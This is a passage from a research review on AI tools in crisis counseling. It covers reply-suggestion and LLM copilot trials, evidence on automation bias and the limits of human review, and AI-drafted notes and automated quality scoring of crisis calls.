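After each shift, the counselors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. The average was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it (p = 0.36). A gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if the tool made no difference. If all 167 questionnaires were independent, the data would be consistent with any effect from lowering the rating by a full point to raising it by 0.3. The true range is wider because counselors filled in several questionnaires each. The trial gives no evidence that the tool helped, but it was too small to rule out a modest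 benefit.

Counselors with the tool also returned fewer questionnaires, an average of 2.7 each compared with 4.4 in the other group. If some of them stopped because the study had become a burden, the remaining answers may make the tool look better than it is.

Replies took 43.8 seconds on average in conversations where counselors used the tool and 47.3 seconds in the others, which was not a significant difference. Chats in the tool's database averaged 49 messages. If counselors wrote half of those, even a real difference of 3.5 seconds per reply would save only about a minute and a half in a conversation that usually lasts 52 minutes. Counselors also chose when to use the tool, so the comparison was not randomized. They tended to use it in longer conversations, which averaged 66 minutes. The researchers take this as a sign that counselors wanted help with difficult cases, although a longer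 chat also offers more chances to use the tool.

Of the 180 requests for suggestions that the researchers could analyze, 116 came at unsuitable moments. Of these, 28 came during the greeting or the goodbye, and 88 came after the counselor had already replied, while the caller was still writing, or when nothing had changed since the last request. Two members of the research team, rather than the counselors, judged that at least one of the five suggestions was usable in 53 of the remaining 64 requests (83 percent). The counselors reproduced a suggestion in 15 of those 53 cases, borrowed parts of one in 21 and wrote something else in 17. They therefore used a well-timed suggestion, in whole or in part, in 36 cases, or one in five of all requests.

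Salmi and colleagues attribute the bad timing to inexperience and lack of trust, and recommend training. They also suggest that the tool could offer help automatically when a counselor has been inactive for a while. That might help a counselor who is stuck, but it would also interrupt one who is thinking. Another explanation is that counselors have no attention to spare for five extracts from other people's conversations during the hardest moment of a chat. The 2021 test supports this explanation, since counselors preferred a few specific instructions from someone senior. When a supervisor is free, a button that alerts them may help more than one that searches old chats.

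Counselors often opened the tool just after a triage worker had handed them a chat. Some were probably only trying it out, but at that point a counselor first needs to read what the person has already written, and a summary would help with that more than a suggested reply.

### A copilot on an Indian WhatsApp line

The largest study of generated replies comes from a WhatsApp crisis line in India, which added an LLM copilot to its chat software on March 8, 2025. Counselors can request a draft, which appears in a separate panel. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* reports that the line gave the copilot to more than 200 counselors, who have used it in more than 200,000 conversations.

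Of the 56 counselors who answered the survey, 98.2 percent called the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, and 89.3 percent expected to keep using it. Most agreed that it helped them structure sentences (83.9 percent), improved their efficiency (80.4 percent) and reduced their stress (78.6 percent). The researchers also interviewed 20 counselors, some of whom valued the copilot for flagging things they had missed. One said it had pointed out the absence of a client's husband, which changed how the counselor saw the whole case.

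The survey went only to the 69 counselors who had used the copilot for at least a month, and the line's leadership helped recruit them. The 98.2 percent figure therefore excludes counselors who had tried it and given up, or had never tried it. The interviews did include people who had never used it, one of whom avoided it to learn the work properly. The efficiency figure is also based on opinion, because the study did not compare how long conversations took with and without the copilot.

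In the first seven months, 108 counselors sent 94,209 messages while using the copilot. The researchers compared each draft with the message sent, using BLEU, a measure of how much wording two texts share, and counted 27,778 messages as substantially edited. The other 70.5 percent includes both drafts that counselors sent almost unchanged and drafts that they rejected. The published figures do not separate the two, so they do not give an acceptance rate or show how much of the text these callers read came from the software.

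An LLM then sorted the edited messages by type of change, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. One message can fall into several categories.

| What the counselor changed | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed an empathy statement | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added an empathy statement | 7.5% |

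The percentages imply a total of about 27,020 messages and not 27,778, a gap too small to affect the pattern.

Counselors thought these drafts contained too many questions and expressed sympathy too often. While researchers watched them work, some counselors removed or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead. Others complained that the copilot moved on to coping techniques before the person had finished explaining the problem. Yet empathetic phrasing was also the benefit that survey respondents most often mentioned unprompted. The drafts may have offered useful phrases but repeated them in message after message, which would explain both reactions. Repetitiveness was the most common complaint.

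*Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* found that young adults with suicidal thoughts linked their bad experiences to replies that felt robotic or too general. Callers sometimes suspect AI even when counselors work without a copilot. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) found such suspicion in 1.5 percent of 75,777 conversations on the same Indian line.

Removing a question from a draft is usually harmless, but removing one about safety can be a mistake. Counselors have often failed to ask about suicide, and a draft that raises it could correct the omission. The Indian study's categories don't separate safety questions from general ones, so they don't show how often counselors deleted a question they should have asked. A crisis line that keeps both drafts and final messages could check this by comparing them.

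### High-risk conversations

Counselors disagreed most about how helpful the copilot was in suicide or self-injury cases. In response to open survey questions, 11 of the 56 respondents (19.6 percent) named these cases as the ones where it helped most, and 8 (14.3 percent) named them as the ones where it helped least.

Experience explains part of the split. Among counselors with less than six months' experience, 9 of 20 agreed that the copilot helped them keep clients physically safe, compared with 29 of the 36 others. All 20 newer counselors still rated the copilot helpful, and they were more likely than the most experienced group to say that it reduced their stress.

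Experienced counselors may be better at recognizing bad drafts and so may find the copilot safer to use. Working patterns could matter as much as experience. One counselor with more than three years' experience, who often had up to three clients at once, valued the copilot's reminders to make further safety checks. Another, with under six months' experience, handled one client at a time and could write a better reply in the time the copilot took to produce a draft. Some survey respondents also said that editing drafts slowed them down, that the copilot did worse in severe cases, and that it was little help in detecting suicidal thoughts.

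These answers suggest treating high-risk conversations differently. When a caller is at high risk, the software could show only a short reminder of any safety question the counselor has not yet asked, instead of a full draft. The counselor would still choose the words, and would not have to read a paragraph of suggested sympathy to find the one useful line. The case for this arrangement is strongest for new counselors, because they have the least practice in telling a good draft from one that only sounds good, and people tend to accept finished text from a machine.

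### Suggestions smaller than a full reply

A tool can also suggest part of a reply, or an idea for one. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* argues that asking counselors to approve complete drafts may favor speed over engagement with the caller. It proposes options such as single empathy statements, safety flags or a limit on how many drafts a counselor can request per conversation. Two earlier experiments tested narrower help.

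The older study involved users of TalkLife, an online platform where mostly untrained people support one another. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, recruited 300 of these peer supporters and randomly assigned them to write with or without AI feedback. All received basic empathy training, then each answered ten existing posts. Those with AI help wrote their own reply first, and the software then suggested sentences to insert or replacements for existing ones.

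Replies written with AI averaged 1.77 on an automated empathy score from 0 to 6, and replies written without it averaged 1.48. The 19.6 percent improvement that the study reports is therefore a gain of about 0.3 points from a low base. Other TalkLife users preferred the AI-assisted reply 46.9 percent of the time and the unaided one 37.4 percent, and otherwise rated them equal. People with no experience of peer support scored 33.7 percent higher with the AI than without it, compared with 12.5 percent for those with experience.

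These results transfer poorly to crisis lines. Sharma and colleagues excluded posts about suicide and self-harm for safety, and they did not ask the people who wrote the posts how the replies made them feel. Trained counselors may also need the opposite kind of help. On TalkLife, replies that expressed more empathy counted as better, whereas the Indian counselors deleted empathy statements from drafts more than four times as often as they added them. Tuning a copilot to raise the empathy score could easily make it more tiresome for those counselors.

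The second experiment, *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026), tested software called CAIA for four weeks with 34 professional counselors in Germany. They work by email at an unhurried pace, rather than on a crisis line, and trained students played their clients. CAIA combines the two mechanisms by retrieving passages from a library of counseling guidance and giving them to an LLM along with the client's messages. It offers summaries of the case, hypotheses about the client's relationships, and suggestions for the next step, such as a question to ask or a task to set.

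Counselors opened the suggestions for the next step most often, accounting for 190 of 1,128 recorded openings. The hypotheses came second, although they drew seven negative comments and three positive ones. Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that counselors can benefit from an idea they disagree with. That is plausible, but the researchers had asked the counselors to explore the tools, so curiosity may account for some of the use.

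Accuracy was the main problem. Counselors reported that the output included details with no basis in the client's message and extracts that left out crucial information. The feature that mapped the client's family and contacts received 14 negative comments and one positive, partly because it gave people the wrong roles. Email counselors have time to check the output against the client's own words, but a crisis counselor who answers in under a minute has much less, so the same error rate would do more damage on a crisis line. A suggested question is safer than a suggested fact in this respect, because the caller can correct a mistaken question.

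### What the studies measured

None of these studies measured whether callers fared better.

| Study | Who used the tool | What it offered | Who was at the other end | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmi and colleagues, 2021 prototype | 24 counselors at 113 | Similar past chats | Simulated callers | Counselors' ratings; experts' guesses about the replies |
| Salmi and colleagues, trial | 27 counselors at 113, compared with 21 others | Replies from past chats | Real callers | Confidence, reply time, use of suggestions |
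| *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* | More than 200 counselors in India | Full drafts | Real callers | Counselors' opinions; edits to drafts |
| Steigerwald and colleagues | 34 email counselors | Summaries, hypotheses, next steps | Students playing clients | Use and comments |
| Sharma and colleagues | 300 peer supporters, about half with AI | Sentences to insert or replace | Existing posts | Empathy in the replies |
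| Astrin and colleagues | Nobody yet | Full drafts | Stored chats | Similarity to counselors' replies |

The Indian study mentions earlier work at the same crisis line in which counselors using the copilot did better on 23 measures of counseling quality. It gives no reference for that work and does not explain who scored the conversations, what the measures were or how the comparison worked, so the result is weak evidence. The scoping review by Crawford and colleagues may find other evidence.

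Good data on callers would not be hard to collect, because the 113 line already asks them to rate their chats. It used those ratings to choose which replies the tool could suggest. To measure the tool's effect on callers, it could make the suggestion button available in a random half of conversations and compare the ratings.

Such a trial would be a feasible size. Two-thirds of suicidal people who used the US network's older chat service found it helpful. A trial would need about 1,330 survey answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 67 to 72 percent. If one caller in four filled in the survey, it would need about 10,600 conversations, which the Indian line would hold in roughly six weeks at the pace Shah and colleagues recorded.

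Callers who are angry or in great distress may skip the survey, so the trial should also record outcomes for every caller, such as whether they left partway through, whether the counselor asked about suicide and whether the conversation ended in an emergency dispatch. The line should log whether counselors sent, edited or rejected each draft, which would fill the gap in the Indian figures.

If a trial randomly assigns conversations, counselors may learn phrases from the copilot and use them in conversations where the button is missing, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. A trial could avoid this by assigning each counselor to one group, as 113 did. It would then need many more counselors than the 48 in that study, because some counselors get better ratings than others with or without software.

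## Automation bias and the limits of human review

Crisis lines that give counselors an AI tool usually say that a human stays in the loop. The Indian line with the LLM copilot, for instance, lets counselors send, edit or discard every draft. This control protects callers only if counselors notice when the software is wrong.

People often miss a machine's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the machine's output and too little to other evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. One is the commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, software might recommend emergency dispatch for a caller who has just agreed to let a sister stay the night. A counselor who requests the dispatch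 anyway makes this error, and police may be sent to the caller's home.

An omission error is a failure to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a texter hints at not being around next week, but the risk model shows no alert. A counselor who would normally have asked about suicide takes the lack of an alert as reassurance and doesn't ask.

Omission errors are harder for a crisis line to find than needless dispatches, which leave a record that 988 requires a supervisor to review. When a counselor fails to ask a question, the transcript can look like any other. Crisis lines already have this problem without AI. Broadbent and colleagues cite guidelines that call for at least three questions to evaluate suicide risk, and services follow them unevenly. Software that reminds counselors to ask should help, but a counselor who depends on the reminder may not ask when it fails to appear.

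### Why crisis work makes checking hard

Counselors tend to use a copilot when they have the least attention to spare for checking its drafts. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, 17 of the 20 counselors interviewed described mental overload as a reason to request a draft. Some reported less accurate drafts when they had several cases open at once. Note-taking adds to the load. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* cites research in which crisis counselors spent considerable time writing and cross-checking notes while trying to support someone.

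Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse. Van Zyl cites reviews in which it was more common when people had to decide quickly, and it affected experienced practitioners too. People also defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A counselor can check a flag on a worrying message by reading that message, but checking a draft reply means remembering what the person wrote 40 messages ago and working out what the draft leaves out.

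Fluent text may also make mistakes harder to notice, as in the earlier example of a sympathetic draft that did not address the clearest sign of danger. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible that fluent wording increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

### The experiments closest to crisis counseling

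Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students who knew triage procedures well. Participants read cases and received triage and assessment advice from a mock AI system. They trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more skeptical of advice that did not match.

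This is partly reassuring, because a counselor who has judged a caller correctly should tend to resist wrong advice. But it also means software is least persuasive when the counselor is wrong and it is right, which is when it could help most. If both are wrong in the same direction, the software's agreement makes the counselor more confident in the mistake. Rosenbacke (2025) calls this a false confirmation. The Beijing operator who underrated the 13-year-old's risk could have become more confident in that rating if GPT-4's equally low score had been available during the call.

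In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested a decision closer to those made on a crisis line, though their participants were not counselors. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight written summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

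Some participants decided without AI, and others received advice from one of two language models. The researchers had trained one model to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants without advice showed no significant bias. When the biased model recommended an action, it influenced clinicians nearly as much as non-experts. Clinicians' odds of choosing the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and non-experts' odds were 1.55 times as high. For Muslim men, the ratios were 1.49 for clinicians and 1.72 for non-experts.

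The wording of the advice mattered. Some participants saw the model only flag calls for risk of violence, without recommending the police, and their decisions showed no significant bias. That group had about 80 clinicians and the result is compatible with an odds ratio as high as 1.65, so it is weak evidence on its own. The data on how far clinicians followed the model are more convincing. A recommendation from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so (odds ratio 2.82), while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect (0.87).

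Flags also had less influence than recommendations when the model was unbiased, raising clinicians' odds by a factor of 1.57 compared with 2.74. A crisis line that chose flags would therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice.

Participants in this experiment read finished summaries with nobody waiting for an answer, and they could not continue the conversation, as a counselor usually would. No published experiment appears to have tested whether working crisis counselors follow wrong AI advice. The 113 trial and the Indian copilot study recorded what counselors did with suggestions, but neither measured how many bad suggestions reached callers.

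### What wrong advice does in medicine and data work

The largest effects come from radiology. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch's team in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

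When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, but they still rated more than half incorrectly.

In another trial, 44 physicians could consult an LLM while working through six written cases. For half of them, the researchers had put serious errors into the LLM's suggestions on three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which did not fully protect them from the LLM's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

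Knowing that the software is often wrong may not be enough either. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a study in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each saw 21 cases, with AI advice that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants found out after each case whether the advice had been correct, but they still accepted half of the 748 wrong recommendations. They reported lower trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, so some of them had doubts and accepted the advice anyway.

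In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in companies' emissions reports. They caught 82 percent of the misspelled figures and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of the errors they could recognize only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A counselor reviewing drafts would probably show the same pattern, correcting a wrong name but missing a misjudged level of risk.

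Some of this deference would also occur with a human adviser. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Counselors in 113's first test copied a senior colleague's advice almost word for word. But a fault in a copilot can affect every conversation in which counselors use it, while a human adviser's mistake usually affects only one.

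### What transfers to a live conversation

These effect sizes do not carry over to a crisis line, because Dratsch's suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, far more often than a usable tool would be, and the answers had no real consequences. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but each might be harder to catch, because a counselor who has seen a hundred good drafts has less reason to read the next one closely. The evidence on this is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers checked later suggestions about equally well whether the first three had all been right or all been wrong.

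Unlike a radiologist reading a mammogram, a counselor in a live conversation can ask questions. If software rates a caller as low risk, the counselor can test that rating in seconds by asking directly about suicide. But a counselor who trusts the rating may not ask, and a caller may not answer honestly. 988's rule that counselors bring up suicide in every conversation is useful because it does not depend on what the software shows.

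A live conversation also has a disadvantage, because advice arrives while the counselor is still forming a view. Most experiments instead give people a complete case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested software that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. It also found signs of over-reliance, so being able to ask questions does not prevent the problem.

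### Why two checks can be worse than one

The usual case for keeping a human in the loop is that two checks are better than one. Suppose that a counselor working alone misses 10 percent of high-risk callers, and that a model misses 14 percent, as Crisis Text Line's reported sensitivity of 86 percent implies. Suppose also that the counselor acts on every correct flag. The pair then misses only the callers whom both miss:

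share missed by the pair = share the model misses × share of those callers whom the counselor also misses

If the counselor's errors are independent of the model's, the counselor misses 10 percent of the 14 percent of high-risk callers the model missed, so the pair misses 1.4 percent. Out of 1,000 high-risk callers, the number missed falls from 100 with the counselor alone to 14 with both.

Suppose instead that the counselor takes the lack of a flag from the model as reassurance, and so misses 40 percent of the callers the model missed. The pair then misses 5.6 percent, four times the rate expected if their errors were independent, though still less than the counselor alone. If the counselor misses more than about 71 percent of the callers the model missed (the counselor's 10 percent miss rate divided by the model's 14 percent), the pair does worse than the counselor would without the software.

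The size of the risk depends on the model. The last column of the table uses a weaker model that misses 38 percent, like the neural network that Broadbent and colleagues tested on SafeUT conversations.

| Share of the callers the model missed whom the counselor also misses | Pair misses, if the model misses 14% | Pair misses, if the model misses 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1.4% | 3.8% |
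| 40% | 5.6% | 15.2% |
| 61% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 80% | 11.2% | 30.4% |

With the weaker model, the pair does worse than the counselor alone once the counselor misses more than about 26 percent of the callers the model missed. With a model that misses only 5 percent of callers, the pair would never do worse than the counselor alone in this calculation, however much the counselor relied on the model. But if the counselor relied on it completely, the pair would miss 5 percent of callers, compared with 0.5 percent if the two checked independently.

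The figure in the 61 percent row was measured in breast screening, not crisis work. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers missed a median of about 61 percent with the prompts and about 29 percent without them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

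The 29 percent also shows that the errors would not be independent even if nobody trusted the software too much. Cancers that the AI missed were often hard for people to see as well. Similarly, a caller who only hints at suicide is hard for both a model and a counselor to recognize. A crisis line should therefore not multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both will miss a caller at risk, even if its counselors are skeptical of the software.

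### Ignoring good advice

The calculation also assumes that counselors act on every correct flag, but they won't. Health Education England, which trained the NHS workforce, describes two reasons why clinicians ignore good advice. One is general skepticism about AI, even when there is strong evidence that it performs well. The other is alert fatigue, which sets in after too many false alarms.

Crisis lines are especially prone to alert fatigue, since only about 15 percent of flags were correct in the earlier triage example. A counselor whose last ten alerts were false alarms may give the eleventh less attention.

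Wrongly dismissing even a small share of correct flags can cancel the benefit of pairing a counselor with a model. In the earlier example, the model misses 14 percent of high-risk callers and the counselor misses 40 percent of those. If the counselor also wrongly dismisses just over 5 percent of the correct flags, the pair misses 10 percent of high-risk callers, the same as the counselor alone. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study rejected 16.5 percent of correct recommendations, though that figure may be slightly high because the researchers counted missing answers as rejections.

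People can also fail to benefit from a model that is better than they are. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Physicians with access to it scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. The trial did not measure why, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

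Human review doesn't always make software safer, because a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. As models improve, crisis lines will need to measure both how often counselors correct the software and how often those corrections are right.

### Losing the skill to check

A counselor needs the same skills to catch a copilot's mistakes as to work without one. If using the copilot weakens those skills, human review becomes less reliable over time, even if the software stays the same.

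The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. The study compared procedures that the doctors did without AI before and after the centers introduced it. The doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or a seasonal pattern could explain part of the fall. It also can't show whether the fall lasts.

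Nobody has measured such a change in crisis counselors. In the Indian survey, 69.6 percent of counselors said that the copilot had improved their skills, but more than half of those interviewed worried about losing skills. One feared being unprepared for phone calls, where the copilot would not be available. New counselors agreed most strongly that it had taught them something, averaging 3.90 out of 5 among those with less than six months' experience, compared with 3.57 among those with more than three years'. They are also the least able to judge, because they have had little chance to see how well they work without it.

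A crisis line could find out at little cost how counselors' unassisted work changes over time by having every counselor handle some conversations without the copilot and tracking the same quality scores. These conversations would also keep counselors in practice for when the software fails.

### Remedies and their evidence

The best-supported remedy for automation bias is to have people record their own judgment before they see the software's. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this with trainee teachers in China, who chose a response to classroom problems and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who judged first gave the right answer 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first copied the advice completely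 in 25.8 percent of cases, compared with 46.8 percent for the other group.

Judging before seeing the advice could make people cling to a wrong first answer, as Bashkirova and Krpan's results suggest. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well (65.2 and 66.2 percent), though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. Participants answered multiple-choice questions at one university, so the size of the benefit for counselors is unknown.

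On a crisis line, the software could hide its risk rating until the counselor has entered their own. This might also prevent omission errors, because a counselor who doesn't know whether there is an alert can't be reassured by the lack of one. The rule should not delay alerts about a suicide attempt already under way.

There is only weak evidence that requiring counselors to change a draft before sending it is an effective safeguard. Beck and colleagues required some reviewers to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These reviewers marked fewer suggestions as wrong and let more errors through than the other reviewers. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent, because they rejected fewer correct suggestions, but this difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

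In that experiment only rejecting a suggestion took extra work, so the result is a good reason to make discarding a draft as easy as sending it. The result does not rule out requiring counselors to edit every draft, since that would add work to accepting one as well. But a hurried counselor can satisfy such a rule by changing a greeting. The 113 line disables copy-and-paste, which is harder to evade because counselors have to retype every word, though its trial did not test whether this caught more mistakes.

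Explaining the software's reasoning does not reliably help reviewers, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that it can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Beck and colleagues found that offering some reviewers a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Reviewers with less favorable views of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions, so hiring skeptics would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. There is better evidence for replacing recommendations with flags, as Adam and colleagues did, and the change costs almost nothing.

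If overload makes counselors accept AI drafts uncritically, handling fewer conversations at once should help, but no study has tested this on a crisis line. Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer missed fewer errors once other factors were accounted for, although time and accuracy were almost unrelated in the raw data. The main danger is that a line uses the time a copilot saves to give each counselor another chat, leaving them too little time to check the drafts. A line that introduces a copilot should keep its limit on simultaneous chats unchanged until it has measured how many errors counselors miss.

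A crisis line can measure counselors' over-reliance on AI by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, mention such "reliance drills" as a way to monitor over-reliance, but give no evidence that drills reduce it. Because a line can't plant bad advice in a conversation with a real caller or hide a genuine alert, it would have to use simulated chats, ideally mixed into training so that counselors don't know which ones contain an error. The tests should include missing alerts as well as bad drafts, since a counselor who is good at catching one may be poor at noticing the other.

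Five planted errors are too few to measure one counselor's performance. If 50 counselors each face five, the line can estimate the share they catch to within about six percentage points, though the estimate is somewhat less precise because some counselors are consistently better than others. Researchers could use the same method to run an experiment that is missing from the research. They would give counselors a simulated chat in which the caller only hints at suicide, and randomly assign them to work either with no software or with a risk model that raises no alert. With only about 30 counselors in each group, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 40 percent in the share who miss the risk.

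## Notes, quality review and training

Software can also write up a conversation after it ends, score how the counselor handled it, or play a caller for trainees. In these roles it never talks to anyone in danger, and a person usually has time to find its mistakes before they affect a caller. Starting with these tasks is therefore safer than starting with live replies, as long as somebody checks the software's work.

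### Notes and forms

After each contact, a counselor writes a summary, picks categories for the caller's problem and fills in a form. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes how the organization added an LLM to Aselo, its open-source software for running helplines. The counselor clicks once, and the LLM writes a three-paragraph summary that the counselor can edit. Tech Matters first tried four formats, and human raters preferred the longer, more structured ones.

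Counselors rated about 60 percent of the summaries in the first live test and called 81 percent of those "very accurate", which is about half of all the summaries. Nobody knows whether the unrated ones were worse. The summaries that counselors marked as inaccurate were usually of conversations too short to fill three paragraphs. The next version adjusts for conversation length.

The summaries also saved some time. Wrap-up, the time a counselor spends on data entry after a chat, took under 30 seconds in more chats and 2 to 60 minutes in fewer. Tech Matters calls the effect small, but small savings matter on a busy line. In the earlier example of 17 counselors and a 10-minute average wait, cutting the time per contact from 30 minutes to 28 would reduce the wait to about 4 minutes, slightly better than hiring an 18th counselor. Counselors may not be able to give up all of that time, though,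 because they also use the minutes after a hard conversation to recover.

A fast wrap-up can also mean that nobody checked the summary. Three paragraphs of 50 words each take nearly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, and Tech Matters found that counselors often used the summaries largely unchanged. Its ratings do not measure how many errors counselors missed. A counselor who has just finished the conversation should notice an invented detail, but may easily overlook an omission because they still remember the missing information, which the next reader will not know.

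A summary may include the line "did not report suicidal thoughts" even though the counselor never asked. If the same person gets in touch again at a busy hour, another counselor may skim that line and feel reassured. Follow-up calls are better protected, because 988's rules require the counselor to assess the risk again. A simple safeguard is to leave this item out of the summary and have the counselor choose between "asked, and the caller said no" and "not asked".

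On a children's helpline, an error in a note can reach child-protection services. The German counseling software that Steigerwald and colleagues tested sometimes gave members of a client's family the wrong roles. The same mistake in a helpline's report could direct an investigation at the wrong adult and leave the child with the one responsible. The child probably never sees the note, so they can't correct it. An investigator may also mistake a machine's paraphrase for the child's own words. Before a record leaves the helpline, the counselor should check every allegation against the transcript and quote the child directly. The helpline should keep the transcript for as long as anyone may rely on the note.

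Supervisors can estimate how often such mistakes get through by comparing a random sample of finished notes with the transcripts. If they check 100 and find no serious error, the true rate is probably below 3 percent. On a line with 1,000 contacts a week, that could still mean up to 30 notes with serious errors a week, so records about children or recent suicide attempts need a larger sample.

Tech Matters also tested whether an LLM could choose the categories. One helpline has 163 of them, and counselors pick up to three for each contact. At two of the three helplines, the LLM beat a baseline that always chose the three most common categories. Counselors then said they had trouble remembering how similar categories differed. They said the long list did not overwhelm them, because they mostly used a few familiar categories. The ten most common categories accounted for about two-thirds of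 all labels. Tech Matters paused the experiment to work on the categories.

### Reviewing every call

Supervisors hear very few of the calls they are responsible for. Protocall Services, an Oregon company that answers 988 calls for New Mexico and serves as a national backup center, took about 560,000 calls in a year. Its staff reviewed less than 3 percent of them, mostly chosen at random, according to the company's *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023). The 988 network requires centers to review 3 percent of the calls it forwards to national backup.

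If a service reviews 3 percent of calls, a counselor who takes 100 calls a month has three reviewed. If the counselor fails to ask about suicide in one call in ten, there is a 73 percent chance that none of the three will include this mistake.

Protocall works with Lyssn, a Seattle company whose software transcribes recorded sessions and scores them within minutes. To adapt the software to crisis calls, Lyssn's clinical team wrote a manual based on federal guidelines for suicide risk assessment, then spent six months labeling 476 calls by hand. They marked each of the 193,257 statements in the calls for core elements of risk assessment. Researchers used some of the calls to train a language model and held back others to test it (Imel, Pace and colleagues, 2024).

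The model agreed with the human raters on whether any risk assessment took place 98 percent as well as they agreed with one another. This figure is a ratio, not an accuracy rate. If two raters agreed on 90 percent of calls, for example, the model would agree with them on about 88 percent. The model's average F1 score for detecting specific elements, such as a question about a plan, was 0.86 for whole calls and 0.66 for single statements. Whole calls are easier because a counselor often raises a subject more than once, and the model needs to catch it only once. Four of the researchers, including Imel, own shares in Lyssn.

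These scores are good enough for choosing which calls a supervisor should hear. Suppose that counselors fail to ask about suicide in 500 of 10,000 calls, and that the software flags 90 percent of those calls and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 925 calls, including 450 in which the counselor didn't ask. A supervisor who listened to 925 calls at random would find about 46 of these. The software would still miss 50, so supervisors should continue to review some calls at random.

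The scores are less suitable for correcting a counselor's individual sentences, because a statement-level F1 of 0.66 means frequent errors. Detecting a question also does little to show how well the counselor asked it. Protocall's chief clinical officer, Brad Pendergraft, hoped the software would eventually detect when a caller hints at wishing never to wake up and the counselor does not follow up. That would be more valuable than checking for a standard question, but Imel and colleagues did not report a score for it.

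Similar software can review written work. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* tested three LLMs on rating sections of 266 safety plans from clinics in New York, such as those on warning signs and on making the person's surroundings safer. A crisis line could use such ratings to find vague plans before follow-up calls, so that counselors can improve them with callers.

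### The trial at Protocall

Detecting a missed question helps callers only if the counselor then handles calls differently. Lyssn and Protocall ran a randomized trial of the software, LyssnCrisis, to test whether its feedback leads to such changes. Lyssn (2023) announced a $2.1 million federal grant for the project. Syfrah (2024), a website that copies entries from the US trial registry, describes the design. For four weeks the software scored every participating counselor's calls without showing anyone the results. The researchers then randomly assigned counselors to receive its feedback for 12 weeks or to continue with Protocall's usual supervision. The second group received the feedback afterward.

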